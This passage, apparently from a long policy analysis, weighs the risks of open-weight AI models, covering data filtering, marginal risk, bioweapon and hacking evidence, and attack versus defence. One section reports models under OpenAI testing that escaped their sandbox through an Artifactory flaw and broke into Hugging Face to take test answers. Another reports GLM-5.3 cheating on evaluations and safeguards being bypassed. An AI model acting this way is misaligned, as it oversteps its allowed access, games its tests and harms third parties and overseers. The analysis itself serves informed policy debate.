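GRAM has faced much weaker attacks than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker would recover part of it. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They measured only how well the models predict text. The cybersecurity module, for instance, learned from academic papers,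 so a model without it might know less about the literature but still be quite good at breaking into computers.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most prominent attempt to remove hacking ability from a leading open-weight model is Moonshot's, which the company announced when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, amid growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and security tasks in its training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

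Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeded if it made the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. The targets had their usual defences switched on. They included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

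| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The cuts prevented 9.5 points of that, or about a sixth. This effect is not trivial, since the released model fails on 19% of tasks and the uncut one on 9.5%. But an attacker who fails with one flaw can usually try another, and a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also found that the released model matched a strong closed model from June on three simulated networks.

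Moonshot AI removed security material only late in training. It describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the model inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the start might have achieved more. Even after the removal, though, the released model scored 47.7 points above K3, which suggests that most of the improvement came from getting better at programming and at working through long tasks. Anthropic gave the same explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. A developer could remove hacking ability gained this way only by making the model a worse programmer, and programming is one of the main reasons people want such models.

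### Dangers that developers must name in advance

All of these safeguards require developers to specify the danger. They must choose subjects to filter out, texts to unlearn, labels for modules, and attacks to use in tamper-resistant training. If misuse targets are too varied for testers to list, as the coverage premise holds, then developers cannot list them either, and safeguards in the weights will have the same gaps as the tests.

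Developers also have to filter the data before training a model, but can test the model only afterward. If a test reveals an unexpected danger, the developer may have to retrain the model from the start on filtered data, or rely on unlearning, which is much easier to undo. Filtering, the most durable safeguard, is therefore available only for dangers foreseen before training. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show how hard it can be to foresee them. A developer who had removed every text on hacking a year earlier would have kept the relevant mathematics, because almost nobody would have thought it dangerous and many people find it useful.

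Models may also infer dangerous information from harmless training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models drew general conclusions from facts scattered across their training data, and they consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that passed a filter.

But the coverage premise is somewhat weaker here, for the same reason as it was with testing. A developer doesn't have to name every pathogen, because filtering out virology covers all viruses at once, including those nobody has thought of using. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to work better than filtering out a narrow topic or trying to remove a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that tendencies are harder to filter out because a model can be rude without any particular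 knowledge, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A broad filter covers more dangers, but it also removes more that honest users need. It makes tests less informative too, since a model that scores poorly in biology because of a filter may still be skilled at hacking.

### Why biology may be the easiest to separate

Supporters of open release can reply that safeguards are best suited to the gravest danger, an engineered pathogen. Such a pathogen could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and it was Amodei's main worry about open weights. Thinking Machines argues that much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials work. A model gets these from particular documents and cannot easily deduce them. Hacking is different because a program's behaviour follows from its code, and a model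 can test its guesses on a computer within seconds.

The experiments broadly support this. *Deep Ignorance* removed biological knowledge with little loss of other abilities, while Moonshot's filtering left most of the hacking ability in place. The two results are not strictly comparable, because *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the start of training and tested for facts, while Moonshot filtered only in the later stages and tested for working attacks. A fairer comparison would filter both subjects from the start and measure what people could do with the resulting models.

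There are several reasons to doubt filtering even in biology. Thinking Machines presents its view as a hypothesis and accepts that a sufficiently capable model might rediscover what its developer had left out. Dangerous and ordinary biology also overlap, so a strict filter would remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers use. A model with a browser can also look up what was filtered out. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk. Filtering protects most where the crucial details are not published anywhere or a novice would not recognise them, and least where a good search engine can find them.

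A carefully filtered model is probably much less useful than an unfiltered one to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, and hostile training with ordinary resources may not change that. This contradicts the absolute form of the fourth premise, at least for biology and in small models. No comparable safeguard exists for hacking. Even in biology, the protection depends on what other developers do, because an attacker who finds that one model lacks virology knowledge can download an equally capable model that has it.

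## How much harm open release adds

An attacker who can already download one capable model gains little from a second that is no better. Many defenders of open release accept that open-weight models can help people do harm. But they argue that because attackers can already use other models and tools, restriction would prevent only the harm a release adds to what these allow, which is called its marginal risk. If this risk is small, keeping the weights of future models private would achieve little, even if the second premise is true and those models could be dangerous.

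### Choosing a baseline

For any one route to harm,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. A release can raise expected harm if more people try to cause harm, a larger share of them succeed, or each success does more damage.

People disagree mainly about the baseline, which is what attackers would have used if the developer had kept the weights private. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times, and 22 attempts succeed with the help of a newly published model.

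| What the criminals would otherwise have used | Successes without the new model | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and manuals | 10 | 12 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 12 | 10 |
| Older open-weight models | 20 | 2 |

All three answers are correct. A developer deciding whether to publish the model should compare it with older open-weight models, because those will remain available even if the new one is held back. Someone asking what a ban on all open-weight releases would have prevented should compare the model with closed ones. A comparison with search engines measures the effect of AI in general, and much of the research on misuse makes only this comparison.

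### The state of the evidence in 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They adapted it from threat modelling, the method security engineers use to work out how someone might attack a system. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
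3. Describe the defences that already exist, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm that these defences would not stop.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Showing that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails is little more than the first step in showing that open release adds harm. Criminals wrote such emails long before language models existed, and a filter may work just as well whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was the discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues, who had made a case for restriction the year before. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it alone does not show that open release increases the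 risk.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but users could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no skill. Several incidents had followed. Some of these models ran on a phone, so stopping their spread was no longer feasible.

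The image models are the clearest example of harm added by open weights in particular, though it is not the kind of mass harm that most supporters of restriction have in mind. People will go on misusing the image models they already have, so releasing another adds little marginal risk. Because a release can't be undone, each one raises the baseline for judging the next and makes the next look safer.

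Kapoor and colleagues stated that the reassuring result for software flaws assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve. They also acknowledged that their procedure covers only known risks and does not weigh them against the benefits of release. Nobody can establish a baseline for an unforeseen danger, so the procedure cannot answer the coverage premise.

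The US government reached a similar position that year. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed one. NTIA's *Public Safety* gives the reasoning. No model at the time, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. Designing such a weapon may also be easier than making it, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and hackers with working methods might not bother to change them.

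Both documents show that nobody had demonstrated a large marginal risk from open weights outside a few areas, but neither shows that the risk was small. NTIA also said its assessment could change if, among other developments, models became much better at multi-step reasoning, and they since have. Only the 2024 view of the burden of proof still stands, which is that those who want a restriction must first show that release adds harm. The coverage premise depends on the opposite view.

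### How small additions compound

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues object to judging releases this way because increases in risk that are each too small to matter can add up to a large one.

Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the expected harm by 10% over its level just before. The expected harm would then be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own release had added only 10%.

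Defences usually improve over the same period. If they cut the harm by 5% between one release and the next, the total after ten rounds is (1.1 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.6 times the original. If they cut it by about 9%, they cancel the 10% increase. These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true ones.

Compounding is a stronger argument for a rule covering all developers than for restraint by one. A developer that holds back while nine others publish prevents very little, and perhaps nothing if a rival releases a similar model the following week, whereas a rule that all ten obeyed would prevent the whole increase. The low marginal risk of a single release is therefore a fair defence of the developer who published it, but a weak argument against a rule for everyone. However, compounding supports such a rule only to the extent that developers in every country follow it. Closed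 models also improve, so part of any growth in harm would occur even if nobody published weights.

### Biological weapons and the novice

The usual worry about biology is that a model could let someone without training do what now takes an expert. Hong and colleagues tested a version of this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

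This is better evidence than a model's score on written questions, because the participants had to do the physical work. It supports NTIA's suspicion that information is not the main obstacle. It does not compare open-weight with closed models, so it bears on open weights only indirectly. If a model gives novices no useful help, publishing its weights does not make it a threat when novices use it.

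The trial could also have missed an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the participants were split evenly and 10% of those without AI would finish the tasks. If AI doubled this to 20%, a trial of this size would give a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. Attackers may be more persistent than volunteers. Most importantly, the trial used models from the middle of 2025. The best open-weight models had surpassed them by late 2026, so the trial cannot show that the open-weight models available now are harmless, let alone those available in 2027.

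Tests of the models are more recent but further removed from laboratory work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which placed the open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A less capable model can therefore add more risk than a better one if it is the best that an attacker can use.

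Biological models are also a concern. NTIA quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that, less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This required access to the weights or something close to it. This case shows how quickly people can extend a published biological model, but not that anyone had bad intentions or made anything dangerous.

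### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation. Greenblatt stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

This expected figure is an average over possible futures. In most years nobody would die, and in a very few a pandemic would kill millions. Greenblatt took the death toll of COVID-19 as about 30 million and thought that open-weight models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, not 100,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to be much deadlier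 than COVID-19.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Expected deaths if it kills 30 million | Expected deaths if it kills 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.33% | about 100,000 | about 330,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

Greenblatt does say that rare, extreme pandemics pull up the average toll and that one attack might inspire others. Either could account for the missing factor of three. The larger problem is that he gives no calculation for the 0.1% and says only that relevant experts seem to hold similar views. One reader commented that the figure looked too low.

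Even ten years without such a pandemic would hardly help anyone determine how much risk open release adds. The chance of getting through the decade without one would be 97% if the added risk were 0.33% a year, and 99.7% if it were ten times smaller.

The harm from open release depends heavily on how many people want to cause a pandemic. Another commenter pointed to a contest in which the security writer Bruce Schneier invited ideas for cheap and devastating terrorist attacks. Readers supplied plenty, yet terrorists rarely attempt such attacks, which suggests that few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but doubted that the number is low enough to rule out a few slightly competent attempts. A widely reported early attack might also increase the number by attracting imitators, as mass shootings have in the United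 States.

Of the evidence on biology, Greenblatt's estimate is the most directly about open weights, because it explicitly compares a world with such open-weight models to one where only closed models have these abilities and their developers guard them well. That baseline may be too favourable to closed models. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's closed o3, if properly elicited, could already give amateurs this kind of help, and noted that it was in use without such safeguards. Open release adds less harm if closed models are poorly protected.

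### Why Greenblatt would not campaign against release

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year would amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage. To outweigh that, publishing the weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to the world's economic output, beyond what the same models would add as closed services. Greenblatt doubted that it would. Even with 30,000 deaths a year, the damage would be $30 billion to $300 billion.

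Greenblatt would have called publication harmful if these were the only considerations, but was more worried about later, much more powerful AI systems escaping human control. Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI, through takeover or other causes, at perhaps 20%. Open-weight models let researchers outside the large companies study how such systems work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths that publication would cause.

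A very small effect is enough to reach that result. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. If a year of open release lowered the later danger by more than this fraction, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. But raising the danger by the same fraction, for instance by speeding up AI progress in general, would double the expected loss. Greenblatt mentions this possibility and judges the net effect to be good. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that judgement, because nobody can measure an effect this small.

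A commenter also questioned the size of the research benefit, saying that safety researchers had made little use of the largest open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of that benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones closed.

Greenblatt did not recommend publication either, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. In Greenblatt's view, a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and should at least remove virology from the training data and campaign for better screening of DNA orders. Filtering the data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and strict screening could remove most of it as long as models only help amateurs with known methods. If both worked as hoped and did not overlap, expected deaths would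 fall from 100,000 to below 25,000. Such measures reduce the marginal risk of a release without preventing the release itself.

Greenblatt also thought open release would probably become harmful once models could make AI research progress perhaps one and a half times as fast, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help. Another concern was models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons. Even then, Greenblatt was unsure that campaigning against open weights would be worthwhile, because it would use up political goodwill and companies might stop publishing such models anyway. The 2025 essay's conclusion applies to models at the level of ability it describes, not to every model since.

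### GLM-5.3 and the tools available to criminals

There is more evidence about hacking. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, got some of its skill at finding flaws from training on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting flaws, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai compared.

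In late September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, though defenders could use it too.

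Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the US government's testers at CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so an ordinary criminal could not have used it instead of GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 was also better than every earlier open-weight model, its release made available a level of skill that most attackers could not have obtained before. How much harm the release adds depends on how many attackers use the model and whom they target.

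The scores may also overstate what a model can do, because a model that reaches an answer by cheating in a test has not shown that it could do the same job against a real target. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

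By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against a large effect, which should show up fairly soon because cyberattacks, unlike pandemics, are frequent. But a month is little time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and investigators of a hacked server usually can't tell which model, if any, the attacker ran on their own computer.

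### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The Institute described Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach this level.

The new ranges have stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, including antivirus software that watches for attacks as they happen. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a range called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

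Ten attempts are too few to establish which model is better at such attacks. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The results do make it unlikely that Kimi's success rate is near zero.

The test conditions matter more for marginal risk than the ranking does. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the institute did not need to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. In June, someone who wanted this level of help had to get past Anthropic's controls on Mythos, but since November they have needed only the weights and rented servers.

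This comparison is about as direct as evidence on open weights gets, since the two models have similar abilities but differ in who can use them and how. However, it is only evidence about the means to cause harm, because the simulated network had no security team that might notice an intruder and respond, and no real organisation was at risk. The comparison also does not show how much Kimi adds to GLM-5.3, which attackers already had, though the institute's claim that no earlier open-weight model had reached this level suggests that Kimi adds something.

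### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted some of what followed. In a forecast to 2027, it expected many groups of attackers to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also thought capable open models would probably make it easier for both attackers and defenders to build AI tools.

On 24 November 2026 the agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not new kinds of attack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

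This is the strongest sign so far that open-weight models have added to real harm from hacking, and it weakens the point Lambert made in October. The models seem to have raised the number of attempts more than the damage from each success. If attackers make three times as many attempts and succeed at the same rate, the harm triples even without any new technique. Tests for unprecedented abilities would not reveal this danger. A test that records the cost of each success, as the AI Security Institute's did, comes closer to detecting it.

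Some attackers evidently used resold accounts that others had obtained from model providers, and they could have carried on if no weights had ever been public. Other attackers would probably have switched to resold accounts if open models had been unavailable. A provider can close a resold account once it discovers it, so restricting open release would have made these attacks more expensive and less reliable without stopping them altogether. How much of the autumn's rise restriction would have prevented depends on how many attackers used each source and how easily they could switch.

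The agency's remark about good practice also bears on whether restriction is necessary. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, then for this route to harm they are an alternative to keeping weights private. But they protect only the organisations that take them, and attackers who can easily try thousands of targets will find more of the organisations that don't.

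## Whether open models help attackers more than defenders

Defenders can download the same models as attackers. A published model might therefore lead to more attacks and still leave people safer, if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The companies behind the July 2026 letter relied on this argument. In the reply published by Anthropic, Amodei thought it "at least as likely" that attackers would gain more.

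The answer depends on what attack and defence each cost, how fast each side can act, and who adopts a new tool first. For a software flaw, the result is the time during which attackers can use it:

days exposed = day the owner installs a fix − day attackers can exploit the flaw

If the result is negative, the owner was never exposed. The figures below are invented and count from the day people start looking for the flaw.

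| Who has the new model | Attackers ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 30 | Day 40 | 10 |
| Both sides, and both work twice as fast | Day 15 | Day 20 | 5 |
| Both sides, but attackers work ten times as fast and defenders twice as fast | Day 3 | Day 20 | 17 |
| Defenders only, working twice as fast | Day 30 | Day 20 | 0 |

If a model speeds up attackers and defenders equally, it shortens the time people are exposed to an attack. That time grows if defenders have to wait for a step that AI does little to shorten, and how long that step takes varies by domain. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into one person after another.

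### Finding, fixing and installing

A software flaw stops being dangerous only after someone finds it, the program's maintainers confirm it, then write and publish a fix, and each owner installs that fix.

Defenders gain most early on, because developers can search their own code for flaws before release, when attackers cannot yet reach it. Each fix also stops every attacker who would later have found the same flaw. Fasano and colleagues report that selected partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

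Maintainers then have to deal with the findings. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of a project in which the security firm's engineers used OpenAI's models to find hundreds of bugs in open-source software. They submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 projects, whose already overstretched maintainers had to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the British security think tank BISI expects the number of known but unrepaired flaws to grow, and thinks this will favour attackers in the near term.

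Attackers gain most once a fix is public but not yet installed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 exploited this delay in six releases of Firefox, building a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without a click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparatory research. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest attempt took 12. If a fix waits a full week for the next release, an attacker that fast has six and a half days to use the exploit before users can install the fix.

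The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about the same in total but failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then ship them faster, which any developer can do with or without AI.

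### Joshua Saxe's case for wide access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe has made one of the fuller arguments that wide access favours defenders, but still thinks open weights seriously help attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (June 2026), Saxe argued that criminals had been wary of closed models because the developer logs everything they do. Even if they got a closed model to comply, an investigator could later read their methods and targets in the logs. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, since anyone could retrain it to comply and run it on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere".

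On 1 July, Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gave reasons to expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack. They are also already losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. A skilled and well-funded team of attackers can break into any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to what it can do. Saxe also observed that AI had been good at deceiving people for several years without transforming crime.

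Saxe concluded that the best closed models should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Saxe argues separately for publishing American weights, fearing that companies in democratic countries will otherwise run their servers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese government. Saxe considers this a greater danger than the help criminals would get. So the claim about defenders supports access to AI in general, but gives little direct support to open weights.

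Parts of the claim are also doubtful. Having many defenders helps only if most of them act, and an organisation that is already losing may lack staff and money more than motivation. The point about skilled attackers ignores unskilled ones, who have the most to gain. The cheap and persistent attacks that the NCSC reported in November are roughly what one would expect if more unskilled attackers had started using AI. Saxe wrote before these attacks increased, when it was still reasonable to say that no crisis had arrived.

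### The Hugging Face break-in

Two weeks after Saxe's second post, the model-hosting site Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attacker turned out to be a group of closed models that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). It had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server running Artifactory. They used a previously unknown flaw they found in Artifactory to escape the test environment, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection.

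The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke in and took solutions from its production database. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI attributes their behaviour to an extreme focus on solving the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents had already used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and had compromised it in early July, which caused an outage.

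Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion from the defender's side. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the intruder's code. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. The company then wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

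Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs of the intrusion with leading closed models through their APIs. The logs contained many real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models.

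When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI had noticed strange activity on its own network and was investigating. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and later shut down the research model.

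People drew different lessons from this. Andrew Ng, who runs the AI newsletter The Batch, called it a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". According to The Next Web, he also claimed that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that claim overstated. OpenAI said that safeguards must keep pace with its models' abilities, and urged defenders to apply for its trusted access programme, which gives vetted organisations fuller use of the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face was more cautious than many who cited it. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

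The break-in is poor evidence for restricting open weights, because the models that carried it out were closed. It strongly supports the view that an open-weight model can be useful to defenders in an emergency. But GLM-5.2 was not the strongest model available, and its task was to read logs, which is less demanding than inventing new attacks. A ban on publishing stronger models would have left GLM-5.2 available, though defenders might need a better model if future attackers conceal their activity more effectively.

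### Whether trusted access would have been enough

Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme only after the attack. If it had joined earlier and the programme had covered this kind of work, it could probably have analysed the logs with a closed model. Providers can therefore reduce refusals for defenders without publishing weights, provided that they vet organisations before an emergency.

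Under trusted access, the evidence would still have left Hugging Face's systems. The logs referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face counted keeping all of this material in-house as a benefit. A provider could offer a private installation of a closed model, but the customer would still depend on the provider to set it up and keep it available. In this case, Hugging Face might also have sent its evidence to the company whose models were attacking it, because neither company knew yet whose models they were.

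Vetting also favours organisations that are easy to vet. Hugging Face is well known and would have had little trouble qualifying, but a small charity or a volunteer who maintains one piece of software may never apply. People can use open weights without applying, but they need hardware and some skill. One reader of Hugging Face's account asked what a victim without expensive servers should do. Another replied that four small AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Most small organisations don't keep that much hardware for emergencies.

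### October 2026 and Lambert's reassessment

The wave of vulnerabilities in October 2026 put far more defenders under pressure. The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, that could let an attacker take control of the computer running a site. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the security firm Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers and outside companies worked on the response for two months.

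They planned to release the fix on 21 October, before publishing the details. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the secret got out more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since at least 17 October. Several sites, including the forum 4chan and the wiki that explains the web comic xkcd, shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the fix. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, came under attack and briefly went offline. Its staff used Anthropic's closed Claude to write repairs for their older versions of PHP, and used models on their own machines to simulate attacks against them.

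The flaw was hard to keep secret partly because it had become easy to find. One company that knew only that something was wrong with PHP found it within a night by telling a leading model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Someone had noticed the flaw in 2024 but hadn't considered it significant.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) was published on 30 October, after what people were calling "Black October". It returned to a claim Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Lambert had expected such a leak to lead to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

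Lambert largely stood by that position, though nervously. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only if the attacker can bring victims to a prepared web page. So far the chaos had affected only people who run large digital services, and even reports of exhausted emergency teams seemed to Lambert a sign that the system was working. Lambert still thought open models provided balance between attack and defence.

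Lambert revised the earlier judgment of "fine" and now expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had warned of a new period of instability, while acknowledging that he was not a security expert and that little separates technology companies working very hard from public infrastructure failing.

The PHP flaws do not settle the dispute about open weights, because Calif found its flaw with a closed model and it is unclear what the early attackers used. The case is more informative about the value of a head start. Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects in April, called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". For hacking, the delay is now at or below the bottom of that range. The AI Security Institute found that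 GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer estimate for GLM-5.3.

Six months is enough for a two-month repair, if someone finds the flaw early and owners install the fix promptly. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for an additional two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, but those two weeks alone would not have been enough.

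### Pathogens and vaccines

Amodei expects defenders to be at a much greater disadvantage in biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even if all went well. His example of defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

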